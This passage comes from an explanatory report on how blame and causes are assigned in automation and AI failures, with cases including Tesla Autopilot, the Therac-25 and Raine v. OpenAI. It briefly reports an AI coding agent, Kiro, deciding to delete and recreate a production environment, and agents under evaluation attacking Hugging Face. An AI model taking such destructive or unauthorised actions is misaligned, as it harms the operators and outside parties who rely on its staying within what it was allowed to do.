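An error can also get past reviewers when the software gives them almost no useful information. Immigrants to the United Kingdom had to prove their English, and many took a test run by the company ETS. ETS tried to find candidates who had sent someone else in their place by using software to search for the same voice on several recordings. As Hoffmann recounts, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious over three years. ETS classed a test as invalid only if two staff members agreed, but they agreed in more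 than half of the flagged cases and classed all the others as questionable. The government cancelled thousands of visas based on these results and began deportations.

When software flags almost every recording, a flag carries very little information. Suppose that 30% of the candidates had cheated and that the software caught them all. To flag 97% of candidates overall, it must also have flagged about 96% of the honest ones. A flag would then raise the probability that a candidate had cheated only from 30% to 31%.

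Hoffmann thinks the reviewers were probably influenced by automation bias and by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first estimate. This is likely but untested, and it is unclear whether the reviewers were experts or had any training in comparing voices. If they had no training, they may have been unable to do better, however hard they tried.

Requiring two people to agree works as a safeguard only if their errors are independent. If each reviewer independently confirms 30% of false flags, both will confirm only 9%. If both follow the software, the second reviewer adds nothing. Sterz and colleagues discuss a common remedy for anchoring, letting people form their own opinion before they see the software's result. But reviewers who receive only flagged recordings know that result before they listen. ETS could have mixed in unflagged recordings and some from candidates whose identity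 was certain. The second group would also have served as planted errors, showing how often reviewers condemned an honest person.

A reviewer who handles one recording at a time may never learn that the software has flagged nearly all of them. Anyone with the totals could have seen that something was wrong without listening to any recordings. ETS and the government were responsible for checking the results as a whole, and their failure to do so was therefore more serious than any mistakes the reviewers made.

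### Control returned in the last second

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times. In *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

This figure doesn't by itself clear the drivers. Nobody can take over a car and avoid a crash in under a second, but the drivers were supposed to be watching the road before the handover. Where video existed, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before the impact.

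The longer period doesn't show that the drivers were at fault either. In all eleven crashes the car had recorded hands on the wheel, and in nine it had given no alert about the driver's engagement until the last minute before the crash, if at all. Most of the drivers had apparently done what the car's monitoring required, but it checked only for hands on the wheel and didn't detect that the drivers weren't paying attention.

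The regulator's later analysis, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), covers many more crashes. In 109 of them, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 82% of 135 Autopilot incidents, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. The sample contains only crashes and leaves out drivers who looked up and braked in time, so 82% is not the rate at which Autopilot drivers miss hazards. Incident databases have a similar gap, because they rarely include reviewers who stop a bad command.

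NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Compared with other companies' systems, Autopilot combined weak monitoring of the driver with few limits on what the car would do by itself. Correcting the steering switched the automatic steering off, which can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The name "Autopilot" may also have led drivers to expect too much of the system. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to address these concerns. The conclusion rests on a principle NHTSA had stated in 2022, that a driver's misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable.

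### The moral crumple zone

People in these positions can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though that person had only limited control over the system. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

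Tempe fits part of this description. The driving system was designed to rely on the operator in the situations it could not handle, after long periods in which the operator had nothing to do. Blaming the operator alone would leave out the disabled brakes, the delay and the missing second person. But some operators are negligent, and this one could have stopped the car and was apparently watching a television show. It would be careless to adopt a general rule that the nearest human is at fault, or that they are a scapegoat.

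The two tests with planted errors help to tell such cases apart:

| Attentive peers | Ordinary reviewers | Where the breakdown lies |
|---|---|---|
| Usually catch the error | Usually catch it | Mainly in the person |
| Usually catch the error | Usually miss it | In both: the person could have avoided it, and the company should have expected it |
| Usually miss the error | Usually miss it | Mainly in the arrangement |

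The Tempe crash belongs in one of the first two rows, depending on how often Uber's other operators looked away from the road. The 2022 Autopilot crashes probably belong in the second, since the hazards were visible and the same failure recurred with many drivers. If the ETS reviewers had no training in comparing voices, the language test would belong in the third.

The table concerns causes, and blame does not always follow causation. A reviewer who approves a dangerous command without reading it has neglected a duty, even if attentive peers would have missed the same command 70% of the time. The reviewer deserves criticism, but the neglect probably made no difference to the outcome, and replacing the reviewer with a more conscientious one would leave most of the danger in place.

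## Who decides on the cause in practice, and what do they gain from the answer?

A company can plant errors, replay a failed run or retrain a model to investigate a failure, but it also decides whether to run these tests and whether to publish the results. It often has a product to protect. Injured people, employees and journalists also have interests in the answer, and they seldom have access to the logs.

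### The Kiro outage

Amazon's 13-hour outage in mainland China, mentioned earlier, began in mid-December 2025 and affected one Amazon Web Services (AWS) service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that engineers had let the Kiro agent make changes. According to four unnamed people, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees added that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineers involved had not needed the usual approval from a second person.

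Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. The company described the event as extremely limited, said that no customer had asked about it, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

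The two accounts conflict less than their labels suggest. Both describe permissions that were too broad, and Amazon doesn't say in its statement whether the agent chose to delete the environment. If it did, the permissions and the agent's choice were both but-for causes of the outage. Another tool could have caused the same outage, which shows that the permissions were dangerous, but not that the agent's choice made no difference. For that, Amazon would also have to show that an engineer given the same bug and permissions would have been about as likely to delete the environment.

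Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has more to lose from "AI error" than from "user error". The employees were not neutral either. Some doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work, and Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to code with them every week. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem, but the public has only the company's summary and anonymous accounts.

After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that this is hard to reconcile with a simple user error. The new rule suggests that Amazon saw a gap in its procedures but, like Replit's repairs, it doesn't establish what caused the failure.

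The records that researchers use mostly omit the dispute, and each retelling moves some of the responsibility from Amazon's procedures to the agent. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), software classified the main cause as "AI", although the description mentions Amazon's denial. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) calls the agent's changes "unauthorized", but in the Financial Times account the engineers had allowed them. Wang and colleagues, who sorted 695 agent incidents, write that Kiro bypassed a required two-person sign-off, but in the original account the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

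### Advice from an old wiki

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that locked customers out of the checkout. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the document.

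The removal could have been a cover-up or the correction of a mistake in a draft, and outsiders can't tell which. Amazon wrote that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, that only one involved AI tools, and that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI". In the same statement, it said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

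If the engineer would have acted differently without the advice, the tool was one of the causes. So were the outdated wiki, the engineer's trust in the answer, and the systems that let one mistake spread so far. Amazon chose to emphasise the systems. Fixing them may well be the best remedy, but that doesn't rule out the other causes.

### The deleted television season

Journalists can also blame AI too readily. Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt incidents offline, found a headline reporting that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

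The press had something to gain from blaming the AI agent, because a story about an agent destroying a television series attracts more readers than one about a staff mistake. The broadcaster had less to gain from blaming its own staff, which embarrassed the organisation, so its finding is more credible. But an organisation can also blame one person's mistake to avoid harder questions, such as why it had no usable backup.

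Only 29 of the 199 incidents that qualified for rebuilding relied on news reports alone, which is reassuring about the facts. But the more detailed sources include companies' postmortems, vendors' confirmations, and accounts by victims or by the researchers who found a flaw, and nearly all of these come from someone with an interest in which cause is blamed. The team's labelling rule adds another bias. When a report names several causes, the labellers record the one closest to the agent's decision, so earlier choices by managers or designers are less likely to be counted.

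### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They argue that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes their product liability claim that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

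OpenAI answered in November that a full reading of the chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company wrote that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed misuse. Its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards.

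None of these points settles the causal question. Earlier suicidal thoughts are evidence of another cause, but a chatbot's replies may also matter most to a person who is already at risk. The 100 referrals show that the system repeatedly responded to signs of danger. OpenAI can cite them as proof that the safeguard worked, and the family can cite them as proof that the company's software had detected the risk and let the conversation continue. Misuse by a teenager who breaks the terms of service may be a cause of what followed, but a developer can also easily foresee it.

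On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. It acknowledged that its safety training can become less reliable in long conversations, which is a limit of the model. This supports the claim that safeguards could fail in this way, but not the claim that a better one would have saved Raine's life. Replaying the conversations with a stronger safeguard could show how ChatGPT would have answered, but not what Raine would then have done.

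Raine's parents had his conversations, but OpenAI holds the records of how it tested the model and which safeguards it considered. The company filed its fuller transcripts under seal, so the public can't check its interpretation of them. Most people who were not part of a conversation have less evidence than Raine's parents did. In a separate case, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs by a deadline eight days after she sued.

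The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding. California's courts have brought lawsuits over OpenAI's GPT-4o together in San Francisco because they raise common questions of fact and law, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The proceeding included 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

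A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. If that argument succeeds, the families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, rather than just that ChatGPT was defective. Either way, they would have to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the vehicle. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

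Tesla blamed McGee, who had admitted responsibility and had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. It argued that no car of that time could have prevented the crash. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had not monitored drivers well enough, and had encouraged them to trust Autopilot too much.

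In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It awarded $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, or 74% of the total, despite its 33% share of fault. The percentages were used to divide the compensation, not to measure cause, and the punitive damages reflected the jury's view of how badly Tesla had behaved.

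Tesla announced that it would appeal. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The parties also disputed access to the data. Minutes after the crash, the car sent Tesla a recording of its sensor data. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the recording years later, Tesla said it could not find it. An independent specialist recovered the data from the car's computer, and the plaintiffs used it at the trial. Tesla said it had made mistakes in handling the data but had not deliberately hidden it. Someone harmed by a chatbot or an agent on a company's servers has no comparable device to examine and can only ask the company or a court for the records.

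### How people divide blame between human and machine

Psychologists have studied how jurors and newspaper readers make these judgments, since they don't apply the but-for test mechanically. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers, each either a human or a machine, shared control of the car. One drove, and the other could step in.

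In some of the stories, only the second driver made an error, by steering from a safe course into the pedestrian. Participants mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In other stories, both drivers made errors, because the first was about to hit the pedestrian and the second failed to step in. When one of the two was a machine, participants blamed it less than they would have blamed a human in its place. Awad and colleagues warn that juries might therefore be too lenient with faulty automation, and suggest that legislation should set safety standards instead.

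The second kind of story resembles most of the cases above, in which a system made an error and a person missed it. The result fits Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone". *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, by Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), also supports this idea. Participants took some account of how hard it was for a driver to take over in time, but still held the driver mainly responsible.

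Other studies have found the opposite tendency. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared crashes by automated cars with similar crashes by human drivers. People blamed both less when the situation was difficult, but blamed the automated cars more overall. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) also found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the human had.

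The findings differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Franklin and colleagues asked how harshly people judge a machine that fails alone, while Awad and colleagues asked how people divide blame when a human has failed too. People could hold machines to a higher standard and still blame them less when a careless person is also involved. That would give a company a good reason to draw attention to the user's mistake. The Benavides verdict only partly fits this pattern. The jury assigned the driver the larger share of blame, but it also punished Tesla severely, and it had heard weeks of evidence instead of reading a short scenario.

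### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Companies can usually choose whether to investigate a failure, but some laws now require it. Article 73 of the EU AI Act obliges the provider of a high-risk AI system to report "serious incidents" to the authorities. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, these are incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
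- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses don't count. The deadline is 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases.

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". A reasonable likelihood is much less than proof, and an indirect link is enough, so a provider can't wait for a complete investigation or avoid the duty by pointing to a second cause. But the provider makes the first judgment about whether a link is likely, and it holds most of the evidence. If it decides that a link is unlikely, an authority may not hear of the incident.

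After reporting, the provider has to investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An urgent repair can destroy the conditions needed for a replay, such as the original prompt, permissions or model version.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the reporting duty in Article 73, which applies only to high-risk systems. However, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, defers the rules for those systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The duty will therefore have little practical effect before those dates, and even afterwards it probably won't cover an ordinary coding agent like Replit's.

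Sidhu and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires the developer of a frontier model to report some kinds of deception by the model, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer has 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Presumptions in the Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation, which a report to an authority doesn't provide. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product even when supplied as an online service, so OpenAI's main argument in California would be weak under it. An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways.

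If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, and it can also order the claimant to disclose evidence that the company needs for its defence.

The other is a set of presumptions:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
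|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

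The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The one in the first row removes much of the advantage of holding the logs, because a company that withholds them is presumed to have sold a defective product. This presumption helps less if the logs never existed or the company deleted them on an ordinary schedule before anyone complained.

Courts use presumptions to decide questions when evidence is missing, so a judgment that relies on one is weak evidence about what happened. Anyone who codes court decisions into an incident database should record whether the claimant proved the causal link or the court presumed it.

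The directive also changes what a company gains from naming another cause. If a defect and a third party's mistake together caused the harm, the company still owes the victim full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of that from the third party. If the victim was also at fault, a court can reduce or refuse compensation. Under these rules, Tesla could not reduce the victims' compensation in a crash like the one in Key Largo by blaming the driver, but a company whose own user was hurt would still have reason to blame the user.

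Many agent failures fall outside the directive because it compensates individuals, not companies, and excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. It would not have covered a loss like SaaStr's. It does cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A person can't normally rely on the directive itself against a private company, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to use its older rules until it adopts the new ones.

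### Investigators who can compel evidence

Courts decide who pays, and they hear mainly the evidence that two opposing sides choose to present. Aviation has a separate system for finding causes. Under the international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. EU law gives investigators immediate access to the site, the wreckage and the flight recorders, and lets them question witnesses. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Tempe crash, can subpoena documents and testimony. Plaintiffs can't use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to dispute the wording.

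The NTSB still depends on manufacturers, because they understand their machines best. It lets them take part in an investigation as "parties", but excludes their lawyers and insurers and controls what they may publish. In 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had released information that suggested the driver was at fault. Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice so that it could speak publicly. The NTSB kept the evidence and published its own findings.

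AI has no equivalent body. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the evaluator METR examined the incident. METR cannot legally demand evidence, so its view of OpenAI's side depended on what the company agreed to share. A victim like Hugging Face can study the traces an attack leaves on its own systems, but the company that ran the agents holds their instructions and written reasoning.

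## What happens when the wrong cause is fixed?

If investigators identify the wrong cause, the repair can leave the danger in place and lead people to believe it is gone. Two cases from before modern AI show how this happens.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine built by the Canadian company AECL. Such machines traditionally had hardware interlocks, which stop the beam from firing unless the right equipment is in place. In the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these interlocks with software checks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six major accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which patients received large overdoses.

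In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was normal practice, and did so again each time the machine stopped. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

AECL could not reproduce the fault. Its engineers suspected one of the switches that told the computer the position of a turntable, which held the equipment for spreading or filtering the beam. They redesigned the system to tolerate the failure of any one switch, and told hospitals that this had made the machine safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yet in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company admitted that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause". Leveson and Turner think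 a software error was probably responsible.

In the next accident, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn in December 1985 after treatment on a machine with the new switch design. The hospital's staff did not believe the machine had given her an overdose, partly because of the promised improvement in safety. They x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL told them that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had been no similar cases.

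Two patients in Tyler, Texas, then received fatal overdoses in March and April 1986. After the first, AECL's engineers again failed to reproduce the fault and suggested an electrical problem at the hospital. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They found that the overdose occurred only when someone edited the treatment data very quickly, as an experienced operator would. While AECL and the FDA were still discussing repairs, a different software fault caused another overdose at Yakima.

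An older machine, the Therac-20, contained the same editing fault. When students at a radiation therapy school in Chicago triggered it, the machine blew fuses but hurt nobody, because independent hardware circuits kept the beam off. The comparison is imperfect because the two machines differed in other ways, but it suggests that the missing hardware protection was as much a cause of the Tyler deaths as the software fault. Unlike fixing that one fault, adding hardware protection can also stop overdoses from software faults that nobody has found yet.

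In September 1985, a consultant recommended an independent check on the turntable's position, without knowing what had gone wrong at Hamilton. Leveson and Turner report that AECL announced hardware protection in February 1987, after four more accidents. A week later the FDA declared the machine defective and called for a hardware interlock on the turntable.

### The 94% statistic

NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) summarises a survey of 5,470 US crashes from 2005 to 2007. Researchers normally gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%, and it was unknown in the other 2%. NHTSA warns that the critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain, and "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

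The percentages add up to 100% because the researchers chose one reason per crash, even if it had several causes. If a driver misjudges a gap at a badly designed junction, the critical reason is the driver's error, although a better junction might also have prevented the crash. The researchers inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they would have missed most internal faults.

Many people ignored the warning. The headline of the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Survey* (2019) put the driver "at fault" in 94% of crashes. A resident testifying to the Maine legislature cited the 94%, along with the 2% for mechanical failure, to argue that vehicle inspections don't make roads safer. The crash survey behind these figures can't support that argument, because its researchers hardly inspected the vehicles.

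Others concluded that automation would eliminate nearly all crashes by removing the driver, an inference that the law-firm site Injury Relief describes and questions. The survey's figures don't support it. Failures to notice something, for example because of distraction, made up 41% of the driver-related reasons, and sleep and similar problems made up another 7%. Together they account for about 45% of all crashes. A machine doesn't get tired or look at a phone, but it can still fail to recognise what it detects, as Uber's car did in Tempe. Another 33% of the driver-related reasons were bad decisions, such as driving too fast, and whether a machine avoids these depends on how its developer designs it to drive. Automation may still prevent most crashes, but only measurements on automated cars can show whether it does.

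The misreading may also have delayed other fixes. Leah Shahum, director of the road safety group Vision Zero Network, argues in Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) that the misreading keeps communities from adopting effective policies and road designs. Her claim is plausible, since a lower speed limit can protect people when a driver makes a mistake. But it is hard to measure how many improvements the misreading prevented.

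### Repairs that miss the fault in AI systems

Few companies publish the cause of an AI failure, the repair and the results, so it is easier to identify repairs that would miss the fault than to document cases of companies making them.

One likely mistake is to retrain users when the problem is that an agent's permissions are too broad. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to "user error", which might suggest training the engineer, but the agent would still have had permission to delete the environment. Amazon made peer review mandatory, so this case doesn't show that retraining failed, and neither does any other incident described above.

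The evidence about approval prompts is better. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that users caught fell from about 17% to about 5%. If the number of prompts caused that decline, adding more could lead users to stop fewer dangerous commands. Suppose an agent issues ten dangerous commands, and prompts cover five of them. At a catch rate of 17%, users stop 0.85 commands on average. If the company extends the prompts to all ten and the rate falls to 5%, users stop only 0.5.

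A therapist at one clinic using the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to them. A Canadian regulator asked the manufacturer, AECL, to stop letting operators continue treatment after such a malfunction by pressing a single key. Leveson and Turner report that AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three.

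A developer might also patch a model when the problem is its data. For example, retraining the model would not have corrected Amazon's outdated wiki, though Amazon did not report trying this.

*MASLab* (2025) analyses the failures of AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, when it ran on a small open model. On two of three benchmarks, formatting errors rather than wrong answers caused 53% and 57% of the failures. A developer who saw only the low scores might try to improve the model's reasoning, when clearer instructions or software that accepts more varied output might help more.

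Spending on security can also leave the main problem unfixed. In the ROGUE-AI study, 86% of real-world harms involved no attacker, so defences against hidden instructions would do little about them.

Luan and colleagues compared repairs directly on their 536 failed agent runs:

| Repair | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| One change at the last step | 1.31% |
| One change at a random step | 3.73% |
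| A critic reviews the failed answer, up to three new attempts | 3.73% |
| The system reflects on its mistakes, up to three new attempts | 4.29% |
| Up to three new attempts with no diagnosis | 6.90% |
| One change at a step with visible symptoms | 20.15% |

General criticism worked no better than trying again. A change at a suspicious step worked much better, though it still left four in five failures unrepaired. Because the agent also received advice specific to the symptom, the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of step mattered.

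### What organisations report doing after incidents

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, examined 9,705 entries from three incident databases, using one news article for each. A language model extracted the reported responses and sorted them into 32 kinds, with up to five per entry. The ranges below are for the three databases, and cover the 6,893 entries that the model classified:

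| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Training and support | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

For another 2,803 entries, the model found no reported response. These made up 5% of entries in the AI Incident Database but 35% in the OECD's collection, so the figure probably depends more on which articles a database links to than on how often organisations do nothing. Lawsuits also get more coverage than internal repairs, and a lack of response gets very little. The study counts announced plans as well as completed actions.

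These figures can't show whether responses match causes, because Popchanovska and colleagues did not code the causes. However, they traced the reported failure and response in five groups of cases. The last column below is an assessment of how well the two match:

| Failure | Reported response | Does it address the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers filed briefs citing cases that AI had invented | Courts imposed fines and other sanctions | Partly. It gives lawyers a reason to check, but no firm reported a new checking procedure |
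| ChatGPT allegedly gave harmful answers to a suicidal teenager | OpenAI promised easier access to emergency services and stronger protections for teenagers | Possibly, depending on how well the protections work in long conversations |
| ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as a murderer | ChatGPT began to search current news articles | Partly. Searching can prevent the error without correcting the model |
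| CNET published AI-written articles with factual errors | It issued corrections, paused the articles and assured readers that an editor had checked them | Only while the pause lasted. The editor's check had already missed the errors |
| Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about refunds | The airline said it would update the chatbot | Unclear, because the reports don't explain why the advice was wrong |

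Repairs are easier to judge when the fault is specific. After Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed internal data, the company revoked the access token, which cut off access to the data. Most news reports don't identify a fault this precisely, so outsiders often can't tell whether the response was the right one.

### How much redesign helped in the MAST study

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used traces from multi-agent systems to develop MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, coordination between agents, and checking. They then tried two repairs on each of two systems without changing the underlying model.

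ChatDev simulates a software company in which agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. The first repair clarified the roles and allowed only senior agents to end a discussion. The second changed the structure so that work went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the work satisfied all the reviews, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds. In AG2, which solved maths problems, the new prompt included an instruction to check each solution, and the new structure had separate agents for solving, coding and verifying.

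| Test | Failed originally | Failed with new prompts | Failed with new structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programs | 75.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short coding tasks) | 10.4% | 9.7% | 8.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4 | 15.3% | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o | 15.8% | 11.0% | 11.2% |

The largest improvement reduced ChatDev's failures from 24 to 19 out of 32 programs, so nearly six in ten still failed. With so few programs, the improvement could be due to chance. The best repair for AG2 removed about a third of its failures. The models used are now old, and current ones would probably fail less often at the same tasks.

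Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures come from the system's design rather than the model's limits. The repairs do show that design matters, since the model stayed the same. But when they changed only the model in another system, MetaGPT, it had 39% fewer "system design" failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A failure's label therefore doesn't determine which repair will prevent it.

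A redesign can also remove something useful. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes an automated search for better versions of a multi-agent system. Better handling of context raised the system's success rate from 40% to 47%, and new verification and communication steps raised it to 53%. When the search could also change the number and types of agents, it dropped the verification, and the success rate fell to 30%.

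### Why the largest cause may not be the best one to fix

In the earlier example of the wiped database, 40 of 100 runs end in a wipe when all three faults are present. If each wipe costs 100, the possible repairs compare as follows:

| Repair | Wipes left per 100 runs | Value of the harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Careful requests | 10 | 3,000 |
| A reviewer who looks | 4 | 3,600 |
| A model that checks its target | 2 | 3,800 |
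| Both the model and the reviewer | 0 | 4,000 |

Repairing the model prevents the most harm, but it is worth only 200 more than repairing the review, so the better choice depends on what each repair costs. If repairing the model costs 1,500, the company's net gain is 2,300. If repairing the review costs 500, its net gain is 3,100. Doing both would gain it only 2,000, because once the review is repaired, repairing the model prevents just four more wipes.

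If the wipes also depend on a shared database, separating it would prevent all 40 and might be cheaper than either.

### What a correct diagnosis is worth

When a failure occurs only if several faults are all present, fixing any one of them prevents it, so it matters little which one is fixed. A mistaken diagnosis does more harm when only one of the possible causes is the real one.

Suppose that a failure will happen once more unless the company repairs its cause, and that it would cost 100. The leading suspect is the cause with a probability of 0.7, and otherwise a second suspect is. Repairing the leading suspect alone costs the price of the repair plus an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30:

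| Plan | Expected cost if each repair costs 10 | Expected cost if each repair costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Repair the leading suspect | 40 | 70 |
| Repair both | 20 | 80 |
| Use a perfect test, then repair the true cause | 10, plus the test | 40, plus the test |

If each repair costs 10, the company should make both, and a perfect test is worth at most 10. If each costs 40, the company should repair only the leading suspect, and the test is worth at most 30. The choice changes at a repair cost of 30, where the second repair costs as much as the loss it is expected to prevent.

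Real tests are sometimes wrong. If a test identifies the right cause 85% of the time, whichever cause it is, a company that follows it pays 40 for the repair and has an expected loss of 15. The total is 55, compared with 70 without the test, so this test is worth only 15.

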